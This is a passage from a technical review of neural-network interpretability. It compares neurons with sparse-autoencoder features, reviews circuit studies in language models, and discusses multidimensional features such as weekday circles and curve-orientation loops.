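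Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without measuring how often such splits succeed. The SAE for mixed3b also covered only one of the layer's branches, which use filters of different sizes. In a later SAE for the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated on that branch had only about 80 percent of its positive weight there. Many features seem to be spread over several branches, so an SAE for one branch will miss features or capture only part of their directions.

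Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to vision transformers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs on activation vectors for image patches from models such as CLIP and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes each activation vector as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of a few unit-length directions. Fel and colleagues used a variant of the method to find 16,000 features in DINOv2. One is active on the shadows of dogs, and another on barbers but not their customers.

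Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee such clear features. Sharma's SAE reproduced 99.78 percent of the variance in the aircraft network, and some features corresponded to recognisable parts, such as the struts between a biplane's wings. But one feature responded only on the Dash 8 family of aircraft, to a landing gear strut and various areas of the fuselage and near the engines. It might represent the aircraft, several of its parts, or something with no simple name.

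In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues compared several ways of judging SAE features in three vision transformers. They adapted the automated score from the Pythia-70M study, which tests how well a description of a feature predicts its activations, by using a captioning model to describe each part of an image. The usual measures, including reconstruction quality and sparsity, did not correlate with this score or with one another. So an SAE that does well on its training objective may be no easier to interpret than one that does badly.

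### Features that occur together, and larger dictionaries

Suppose wheels add (1, 0) to the activation vector, windscreens add (0, 1), and the two always occur together in equal amounts. Every activation vector is then a multiple of (1, 1). No method that uses only these vectors can find the two original directions, because a single feature along (0.71, 0.71) explains the data just as well.

An L1 penalty makes the problem worse, since it pushes the SAE towards the merged feature even if wheels and windscreens sometimes occur apart. Describing (1, 1) with two features takes 1 + 1 = 2 units of activation, while the merged feature takes only 1.41. The network itself may also have merged the two features, in which case the SAE should recover their sum. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, pairs of features that always occurred together had separate directions when they were very rare, but collapsed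 into their sum as they became more common.

The size of the dictionary matters for a similar reason. Suppose an edge produces activations (3, 0) and an edge with fur on one side produces (3, 1). A dictionary with only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes the furry edge as an edge plus fur, with a sparsity penalty of 4. A larger dictionary can include a third direction, (0.95, 0.32), which describes it with a penalty of 3.16. The general edge feature then doesn't activate on furry edges, although they are still edges. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so we can't use reconstruction error to determine which one matches the network's own features. Gorton observed a similar split, in which one neuron gave rise to a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

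Fel and colleagues compared SAE dictionaries of different sizes with a classifier's class weights, which are directions it certainly uses. For each class they took the highest dot product with any SAE direction, where 1 would be a perfect match, and averaged the results. For a vision transformer, a TopK SAE scored 0.13 with 512 features and 0.29 with 32,000. For ConvNeXt, the score stayed at 0.17 at every size. These scores are low, but the test is probably too strict, because class weights are used to compute class scores from activations, while decoder directions are used to reconstruct the activations. The two need not coincide even in a perfect dictionary.

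### Two training runs, two dictionaries

Training an SAE from different random starting weights can lead to different features. Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on activations from DINOv2, then paired the directions from different runs to maximise the average cosine. Every dictionary in the table has 2,000 features, of which about 90 percent are inactive for a typical vector. The two NMF methods are variants of CRAFT's factorisation that accept negative activations.

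| Method | Variance reproduced | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Fel and colleagues take a value of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the features recur and the rest are new. The average alone doesn't establish this, since it would be the same if every feature recurred only approximately. Either way, an image made for one TopK direction may have no close counterpart in the next run.

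The last row shows the proposed remedy. An archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors (in practice, of 32,000 cluster centres), and the relaxed version allows small departures from this. It learns directions that agree much better between runs, and it reconstructs activations almost as well as TopK.

The constraint can also exclude the correct direction. If every striped animal in the data appears with at least as much grass as stripes, no average of the activations points along (1, 0), the direction for stripes alone. All the runs could then produce the same direction, one that mixes stripes with grass.

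A test with known answers partly addresses this worry. The team made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether a single feature could be used to predict each object's presence. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94 percent for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81 percent for the TopK SAE. The TopK result is weaker than it looks, because always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the set. Each SAE also had exactly as many features as there were objects, and nobody knows that number for a real layer.

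### Very large activations

In language models, some of the disagreement between runs comes from outliers in the residual stream. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if another run contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. They ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened when each was removed. Researchers would be most likely to study the highest-ranked features, but in five models with strong outliers, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 features chosen at random.

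This again happens because one vector has many decompositions. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and a typical outlier vector is (100, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with an activation of 100 reproduces it. Two features along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with an activation of 100, also reproduce it because their second coordinates cancel. Many other pairs work too, and TopK does not favour any of these decompositions if it allows enough active features for a pair. Removing one feature of the pair leaves (50, 87) or (50, −87), which adds a large error to a coordinate that should be 0. The removed feature therefore looks very important, although it only helps to cancel the other.

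An L1 penalty is 100 for the single feature and 200 for the pair, so it favours the single feature. This matches the experiments, where adding the penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the shared portion of the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent and hardly changed sparsity or reconstruction. For SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the shared portion was 95 to 100 percent in all eight models the team tested.

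Another remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back after reconstruction. In the models where important features were less reproducible than average, this raised the shared portion of the top 50 features from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. It also improved the reconstruction of everything else by up to 33.9 percent.

Vision transformers have a similar problem, apparently because they reuse some background patches for internal calculations. In DINOv2, one direction carried 96.2 percent of the variance. An SAE left only 1.3 percent of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3 percent of the variance outside that direction. Subtracting the direction hardly helped here, reducing the second figure to 33.3 percent. Giving the transformer extra tokens for its calculations cut the dominant direction's share to about 4 percent and nearly closed the gap between the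 two figures. There could be a similar gap behind a figure like Sharma's 99.78 percent.

Outliers don't explain all the disagreement between runs. Even after Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, only 44 to 68 percent of all features were shared. They also cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs for Llama-3-8B shared just 30 percent. One possible explanation is that a layer has far more features than the dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection of real ones. Another comes from work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which Delisle and Tan summarise as finding that unstable features mostly span the same subspaces from run to run, and that the stable ones carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Two runs might then find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of directions, so the image for any one of those directions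 would depend on the run.

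## Neurons compared with learned directions

Learned directions have drawbacks that neurons don't. Someone has to train a dictionary for each layer, the dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained, and a second training run may produce different directions. Whether to use them anyway depends on how much better they are than neurons, which researchers have measured in at least five ways. In this table, a unit can be a neuron or a direction.

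| Question | Typical test |
|---|---|
| Do the unit's top images look alike? | People or a program judge their similarity |
| Can someone predict the unit's response to a new input? | People or a program guess which of two images activates it more |
| How much of a layer does a set of units cover? | Measure the variance that the set reproduces |
| How few units explain one behaviour? | Keep those units and set all others to their average values |
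| Does changing the units change the output? | Switch them off or amplify them |

Comparing directions by how uniform their top photographs are can give a different result from comparing them by how well they separate a concept from everything else. In the earlier example with dogs and grass, an equal mix of two neurons had more uniform top photographs than the dog neuron, but the dog neuron separated dogs from everything else perfectly.

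Oikarinen (2026) points out in *Beyond Top Activations* that explanations of a neuron's effect on the output need different tests from explanations of what activates it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's influence on the output comes fairly evenly from all inputs, not mainly from those that activate it most. If so, even a perfectly coherent set of top images covers only a small part of what the neuron does.

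### An automatic score for coherence

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced human raters with a program. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between the five images that most activate a direction. They measure similarity with LPIPS, which compares how two images activate a separate, already trained network.

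To check the program against people, they gave it the two-photograph task that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had given to human participants. The program chose whichever photograph was more similar to one of the nine strongly activating references. In the early layers of ResNet-50, its choices agreed with people's moderately well, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was worse in later layers, so the team used the index only on an early layer with 256 channels. That layer came from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, while the human data came from networks trained on ImageNet, so the check doesn't fully cover the network in the main experiment.

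The team compared the neurons with directions from principal component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation, sparse autoencoders, k-means, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values vary independently. K-means, which uses the centres of groups of activation vectors as directions, had the highest average index, at −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder (higher is better; the units are arbitrary). Using 128, 256 or 512 groups made no difference.

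The program also had to predict responses from the middle of each unit's range. Its accuracy fell for both neurons and k-means directions but stayed higher for k-means. The advantage was largest when the program compared images by average colour and smallest when it compared them by class label.

However, k-means has a built-in advantage on this index. It groups images with similar activations, and in an early layer such images tend to look alike, especially when similarity is measured by comparing network activations. Klindt and colleagues also found that clusters scored higher than neurons in untrained networks. A high index is therefore weak evidence that a direction is a feature the network learned.

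The same study tested neuron arithmetic more systematically than the 2017 article, which only showed examples. For every pair of neurons a and b in the layer, the team calculated

synergy = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

where II is the interpretability index. They first divided out differences in the neurons' typical activations, so the sum doesn't depend on arbitrary units. Most sums were less coherent than the better neuron of the pair, but a good fraction were more coherent. Pairs whose activations rose and fell together did slightly better, and neurons that were already coherent had the least to gain.

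Klindt and colleagues then applied the method to recordings from 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques. K-means directions were again more coherent and more predictable than individual sites. They also used recordings of 159 neurons in a macaque face area, from which an earlier analysis had concluded that single neurons represent separate, meaningful properties of faces. The k-means clusters corresponded to such properties even more closely than single neurons did.

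In brain scans of eight people, the clusters also matched better between people and between sessions than individual voxels did. A voxel is a small cube of brain tissue containing many neurons, so this comparison doesn't test single neurons. Combining many voxels reduces measurement noise, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Splitting one neuron's top images

A researcher may also start from a mixed neuron and look for directions that separate its meanings. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, did this in a late layer of InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet:

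1. Take the 100 images that most activate the neuron.
2. Average each of the layer's 2,048 channels over all positions, which gives one vector per image.
3. Group the images whose vectors are close together, and discard outliers and groups of fewer than five.
4. Average the vectors in each group and scale the result to length 1. This is a concept vector.

Neuron 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and three images of netting. The netting group was too small to keep, so the method returned two concept vectors. The team made an optimised image for the neuron and for each vector. They found the neuron's image unrecognisable, while the apple vector's image showed round shapes with a hollow for the stem and the sports vector's image showed large green areas like playing fields.

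The number of meanings the method finds for a neuron depends partly on a distance threshold that the user sets. For neuron 1, which responds to underwater scenes, the method separated scuba divers from coral and other general scenes at one threshold and merged them at a higher one.

Eight people, three of them experts, looked at the images with the largest projections on the concept vectors. They identified an intruder image from another concept every time and agreed with proposed labels 97 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the vectors have coherent top images, but the participants didn't do the same task for neurons, so the test doesn't show how much the vectors improve on neurons.

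O'Mahony and colleagues also report that the images in a group align much more closely with their concept vector than with the neuron's axis. This is almost guaranteed, because the vector is the group's average, and it doesn't make the vector a good detector. Suppose apples give three neurons the activations (10, 7, 0) and sports scenes give (10, 0, 7). The first neuron has the same activation for both. The apple vector is (0.82, 0.57, 0), and its dot product is 12.2 with apples and 8.2 with sports scenes, so it separates them only somewhat. In this example, the second neuron alone separates them better than the learned direction does, with an activation of 7 for apples and 0 for sports scenes.

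### How much of a layer a few directions cover

A set of coherent neurons may still leave out most of what a layer represents. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The paper reports that relatively few components account for much of the variance, strongly affect what the network does, and are significantly more interpretable than neurons. It recommends explaining networks like AlexNet with such directions instead of neurons.

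No set of ten neurons can account for more variance than the first ten principal components, because principal component analysis chooses components to maximise the variance they account for. If two neurons always have equal activations, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the direction (0.71, 0.71) accounts for all the variance and each neuron accounts for half.

A more informative test is to remove directions and measure how much accuracy falls. In most layers of AlexNet, Dey and colleagues found that removing the highest-variance components lowered accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. This shows that the components carry information the network uses. But in the example with two equal neurons, removing the shared direction destroys all the information, while removing one neuron leaves an exact copy in the other. The result may therefore mostly reflect overlap between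 neurons. The comparison would be fairer if both removals took out the same amount of variance.

A direction that covers the most variance isn't necessarily a feature. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues tested several methods on artificial stripe-detecting filters that they knew varied in stripe spacing, angle, and the order of light and dark. ICA recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis missed the angle, perhaps because its directions have to be perpendicular. In GoogLeNet's first layer, ICA found all seven properties the team expected, and principal component analysis found five.

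The team judged these matches by looking at images, and they warn that this can lead people to see what they expect. However, they avoided one limitation of ordinary feature visualisation by making a series of images for each direction, at points between the lowest and highest observed values, so that a viewer could see what changes across that range.

### Neurons and features in a grammar task

These vision studies favour learned directions mainly for coherence and coverage. Researchers have mostly used language models to study a separate question, whether a few neurons can explain a particular behaviour. They look for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for how the model does one task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features, and finds that the neuron circuits are no larger.

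The main task is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should continue with "have", not "has". The team measured the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The sentences in a pair differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural.

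Two numbers describe how good a circuit is. Suppose the difference between the verbs' scores is 5 in the intact model and 1 when every unit is set to its average activation. If the circuit works normally and everything else is at its average, the difference might be 4.6. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If only the circuit is at its average, the difference might be 1.4, which gives a completeness of (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (Completeness has a different meaning here than in the work on principal components.)

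### Which activations count as neurons

The result depends partly on which numbers count as neurons in the comparison. In an MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, then a matrix mixes the activations, and the block adds the output to the residual stream. Earlier work on circuits compared SAE features with the coordinates of this output. Neither these coordinates nor those of the residual stream are the MLP's neurons.

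The team used the activations from before the mixing instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. This is probably the paper's most important finding, because it means earlier comparisons had tested SAEs against the wrong neurons. The result doesn't conflict with the poor scores that Cunningham and colleagues found for single axes, since those axes belonged to the residual stream.

### Scoring each neuron's contribution

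With hundreds of thousands of neurons, nobody can test every combination, so the team scored each neuron separately and kept those with the highest scores. The basic score is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient of the difference between the verbs' scores. If a neuron's activation is 4 for "secretaries" and 1 for "secretary", and the gradient is 0.2, its score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

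A gradient is only reliable for small changes, so a common alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations (ten in these experiments). With this method, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

The gap closed with another method, RelP, which calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy gives the same output for the sentence being analysed, but RelP treats the attention weights, the scale of the normalisation step and one factor of the activation function as constants when it traces effects backwards. The rest of the computation is linear except for products of two activations, where RelP gives each factor half the credit. For example, if the product is 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for the first and 3 × 2 for the second. The total is 12, which counts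 the product twice. Halving both gives 3 each and the correct total of 6. RelP needs only one backward pass. The team tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and covered the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream. Each had eight times as many features as the vectors it decomposed had dimensions. The circuit could also include an SAE's reconstruction error when that error was important enough.

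RelP improved the circuits made of MLP neurons, but it helped SAEs on the MLP outputs only slightly and SAEs on the residual stream not at all. So neurons matched SAEs partly because the new scoring method suits neurons, and a method designed for SAE features might let those outperform neurons again. For Google's Gemma 2 models, with SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, the paper reports only that neurons approach the SAEs' performance.

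The figure of "about 200 neurons" also makes the circuit sound simpler than it is. In that figure, one neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two units. When the team also looked for the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 percent.

### Whether the neurons in a circuit make sense

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The team examined 500 neurons in the circuit for one sentence pattern, using example texts and automatically written descriptions. Some neurons fit the task well, such as one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages, though its automatic description refers vaguely to words for qualities or categories. Another neuron responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns, so its positive and negative activations seem to mean different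 things.

A second task asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Using RelP, the team found 257 important neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states.

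They then varied a single neuron from the "say a capital" group across 50 such questions. In most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. This is strong evidence that one neuron can have a consistent, recognisable effect, and it comes from changing the output rather than from looking at top examples.

The six groups are weaker evidence about neurons in general, because people chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions and chose a suitable strength for each group. The other 234 neurons in the circuit may be much harder to explain. The paper acknowledges that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

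### The same tests with SAE features

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ask whether the same units recur across examples of a task, and whether removing them harms performance on that task more than on others. Their six tasks include addition, evaluating logical expressions, and multiple-choice science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples, they took the top 10 percent of units by a score related to integrated gradients. The task's circuit consists of the units selected in at least half of the examples. They set these units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

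Most of the study compares neurons with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but the team repeated the tests on Gemma 2 2B with SAE features from the residual stream. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

| Measure | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Units in a task's circuit | 2,242 | 226 |
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Extra accuracy lost when a task loses its own circuit instead of another task's | 29.7% | 28.3% |

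SAE features were about as specific to a task as neurons, and removing either did similar damage. For both, most of the units that mattered for one example mattered in fewer than half of the others. Addition explains most of the difference in the second row, with 41 percent for features and 4 percent for neurons. Increasing the dictionary size from 16,000 to 65,000 features per layer did not make the feature circuits more consistent.

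Li and Subramani describe these results as consistent with the finding that neuron circuits are as small as SAE circuits, even though the neuron circuits here are about ten times larger. The selection rule produces most of that difference. They selected 10 percent of the model's 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000 per example, but for features they selected 10 percent of only those that responded differently to the original and an altered version of the input, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The neuron circuits therefore started out roughly 8 to 22 times larger, whether or not the task needed that many neurons. Comparing circuits of equal size would test the finding better than comparing equal percentages.

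The two studies also test circuits differently. In the grammar experiments, a circuit had to do the task while everything else stayed at its average. Li and Subramani only removed circuits, which can show that a set of units is necessary for a task but not that it can do the task alone.

The test may also understate how much the features matter, because of how the team handled SAE errors. An SAE doesn't reproduce the residual stream exactly, so the team added the missing part back at every layer, using its values from the run with no features removed. Later layers therefore still received these original values when features were removed. The missing part was up to 53 percent of the variance in one layer.

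Units that recur across examples may not be the ones that determine the model's answer. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. Removing the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each example's own most important features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence's template, and that the features that select the name vary between examples.

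They also compared RelP with the integrated-gradients method across five models. Of all the neurons that appeared in either method's circuit for a task, on average only 16 percent appeared in both. Which neurons a circuit includes therefore depends heavily on how researchers score them, even when the circuits pass similar tests.

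## Features that are not single directions in one layer

Neurons and SAE features are both single directions in one layer, so comparing them can't show whether features have that form at all. The linear representation hypothesis says that they do, for some features in its weak form and for every feature in its strong form. Under the strong form, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions v₁, v₂ and so on, multiplied by the amounts of the features present:

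h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

The LessWrong essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the weak form as well supported and the strong form as much more speculative. Finding many features that are directions is little evidence that all features are, especially when the methods can only find directions.

### What probes, steering and dictionaries can establish

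A linear probe is a classifier that detects a property from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) traces evidence from such probes back to Alain and Bengio, who found in 2016 that probes detected features like cats and dogs better in deeper layers of a vision model. For language models, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) cites directions for whether a statement is true, positions on an Othello board, latitude and birth year.

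Probes show that activations contain information, but they don't show whether the network uses it. For example, Engels and colleagues mention a U-shaped arrangement of numbers in one model that turned out to have no causal role.

Steering reveals effects on the output, but it can also mislead. Suppose one neuron varies with a property but doesn't affect later layers, while a second neuron affects the output but doesn't vary with the property. Two inputs give the activations (0, 0) and (2, 0). If we change the first input's projection on (0.71, 0.71) to match the second's, its activations become (1, 1), and the output changes because the second neuron has gone from 0 to 1. The direction correlates with the property and controls the output, but the network never used it to connect the property to the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that interventions on directions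 and planes can create this kind of illusion.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the weakest test of the strong form, because they assume that activations are sums of directions and return a list of directions for any data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns are kept random or nearly random. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs. A list of interpretable directions is therefore poor evidence that the network is built from them.

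### Two meanings of "linear"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "linear", which researchers have used for at least three distinct things, according to *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Garg and colleagues distinguish storing features linearly in a layer from being able to recover them with a linear calculation. The three features at 120 degrees show the difference, since the layer stores them by addition but dot products cannot recover them exactly.

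In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah separates the claim that representations are mathematically linear from the claim that features are one-dimensional. A representation is linear in his sense if features combine by adding their vectors and a more intense feature has a longer vector. Neither property requires a feature to have only one dimension. He considers linearity the much more important claim, because most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but if features didn't combine by addition, even the meaning of the weights would be an open question again.

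### Why a circle suits the days of the week

A single direction is an awkward way to represent the days of the week because they repeat. If a network placed Monday to Sunday at 1 to 7 along a line, Sunday would lie six steps from Monday, even though Monday follows Sunday. Computing "two days later" would mean adding 2 for Monday to Friday and subtracting 5 for Saturday and Sunday.

On a circle, each day lies 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees after the one before:

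| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

All neighbouring days are now equally far apart, and "two days later" is always a rotation of about 103 degrees. But identifying the day requires both coordinates, because the first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The orientation of a curve in a photograph has the same structure, because it returns to its starting point after a full turn.

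A dictionary of single directions can still describe a circle by having each direction respond to one slice of it. If an SAE may use only one direction for each point, the largest error with four evenly spaced directions is 71 percent of the circle's radius. As the dictionary grows and the slices get thinner, this error falls to 38 percent with eight directions, 20 percent with 16 and 10 percent with 32.

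Four directions would be enough to remove the error if each point could use two of them, but a sparsity penalty discourages this, just as it favoured one merged feature for wheels and windscreens. So the number of slices depends on the dictionary's size and penalty, and we can learn little about the network from it.

### Finding circles in language models

Latitude and longitude fill a plane, but they could be two separate features that occur together, so occupying two dimensions isn't enough to make something a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. The circle of days passes this test. Its coordinates aren't independent, because a first coordinate of −0.90 means the day must be Thursday or Friday, and no line through the circle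 passes close to most of the days.

Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the team used two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information that either coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that lies within a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

They searched for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a language model from the French company Mistral, starting from ordinary SAEs:

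1. Group SAE directions that have a high cosine similarity to each other, since the slices of one circle should end up together.
2. Reconstruct the activations using only one group of directions.
3. Plot the result along its main axes of variation, and calculate the two scores.

In GPT-2, this revealed circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order. The three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the scores. They usually varied most in the intensity of the feature, so the shape was closer to a cone than a circle. This fits Olah's definition, in which every point on the circle should move outwards as the feature becomes more intense.

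The team then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly despite having the circles, so the presence of circles doesn't imply that a model can do the task.

In the main test, the researchers moved one day's position on the circle to another day's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activations. Points elsewhere in the plane also worked, and the model's answer depended mostly on their angle. The plane found using the SAE groups did nearly as well as one fitted to the task, and it worked much better when reused in a nearby layer.

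These interventions are strong evidence that the models read the day from a plane, but weaker evidence about how they do the arithmetic, because a model could read the day from its angle and then add the two days by some other method. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and others in which a model represents cyclic concepts in a circle but doesn't use the circle for the calculation.

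Engels and colleagues found few other groups they could interpret, and don't know whether this is because multi-dimensional features are rare, because they have more than two dimensions, or because their method missed them.

### A ring or seven spokes

The seven days of the week can lie on a circle without the space between them meaning anything. Olah suggests testing whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would count in favour of one continuous feature over a collection of separate ones. Engels and colleagues had found something similar in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

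Gupta and colleagues repeated this in Llama 3.1 8B with clock times. The shifts went in the expected directions but were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

The shifts also seemed to have no effect. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along another direction, which did separate early from late times, changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day, but not on the circle.

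Activations for sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fall in the gaps either. As such sentences became more evenly balanced between the two days, the activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke rather than around the circle towards the other day.

When the team moved activations around the circle in an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. In a layer near the output, the same movement changed the output more smoothly, which may explain why earlier work had found a continuous effect. Part of the step pattern arises because the model has seven separate words to choose from, but some of it remained after the team excluded those words from the measurement.

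The weekday circle is a weaker example of a continuous feature than it first seemed, because seven separate directions that happen to lie in one plane would explain most of the results. Listing the seven directions would, however, leave out their order. Weekdays may be an unusually hard case because there are only seven. A property that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve, is a better test.

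### Learning blocks of directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) changes the SAE so that its units can have several dimensions. Its block-sparse featurisers divide a dictionary into blocks of, say, three directions. For each activation vector, the featuriser keeps the blocks with the largest total activation and sets the others to zero. The coordinates inside an active block can take any value, including negative ones.

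If a block's two coordinates are (3, 4), the vector's length of 5 measures how strongly the feature is present, and its angle of about 53 degrees shows which version of the feature it is. The axes within a block are arbitrary because rotated axes describe the same plane, so the team plots each block along its main axes of variation.

In a test on artificial data made by adding known circles, spheres and other shapes, blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of each shape's variance, while an ordinary TopK SAE recovered about 53 percent. Because the data were sums of the kind the method assumes, this shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

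The true features of real activations are unknown, so the team compared how many bits blocks and single directions need to describe the activations. The total includes the bits needed to specify which units are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks save the most on specifying which units are active. Choosing 4 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 35 bits, while choosing 12 directions out of 3,000 takes about 110. For DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest.

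Shorter descriptions don't prove that the network works in blocks, but another result also suggests that it does. Blocks that could use 16 dimensions used only about three on average, as measured by the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the largest axis. For example, variances of 4, 4 and 1 give a stable rank of 9/4 = 2.25. Other blocks followed physical properties of a scene. When the team rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun, one block's length rose and fell with the amount of light on the object, whatever the object was.

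### The curve detectors as one feature

In GoogLeNet, each curve-detector neuron and each of Gorton's SAE features responds to curves in a narrow range of orientations, while a single block responds to curves in all of them. On this view, the missing detectors that Gorton found are additional sections of one loop rather than separate features of the network.

The loop is not a flat circle. For a curve at orientation θ, Fel and colleagues split the block's output into parts that repeat at different rates:

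m(θ) = a₁(cos θ, sin θ) + a₂(cos 2θ, sin 2θ) + a₃(cos 3θ, sin 3θ) + …

Each bracket corresponds to a separate plane in activation space. The first component repeats every 360 degrees and accounts for 59 percent of the variance, the second repeats every 180 degrees and accounts for 18 percent, and the third repeats every 120 degrees and accounts for 12 percent. Although orientation is a single quantity, the loop it traces spans at least six dimensions. The 180-degree component would also explain why some curve neurons respond to two opposite orientations.

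The extra dimensions may help the network tell similar curves apart. Two curves 30 degrees apart would have a cosine of 0.87 if only the first part existed, but the cosine is about 0.68 with all three parts in these proportions. Olah had suspected something like this two years earlier, and warned that a clean circle in the first few axes could tempt people to dismiss the rest as noise.

The synthetic curves covered the full range of orientations, so this loop doesn't have the gaps that Gupta and colleagues found between weekdays. But the team did not test whether later layers use the loop as a whole. Many team members work at Goodfire, so independent tests would be useful.

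### Showing a feature as a series of images

A single optimised image can show only one point on such a loop. A series can show how the feature varies. For a flat circle with perpendicular axes u₁ and u₂, we can choose an angle, calculate the direction

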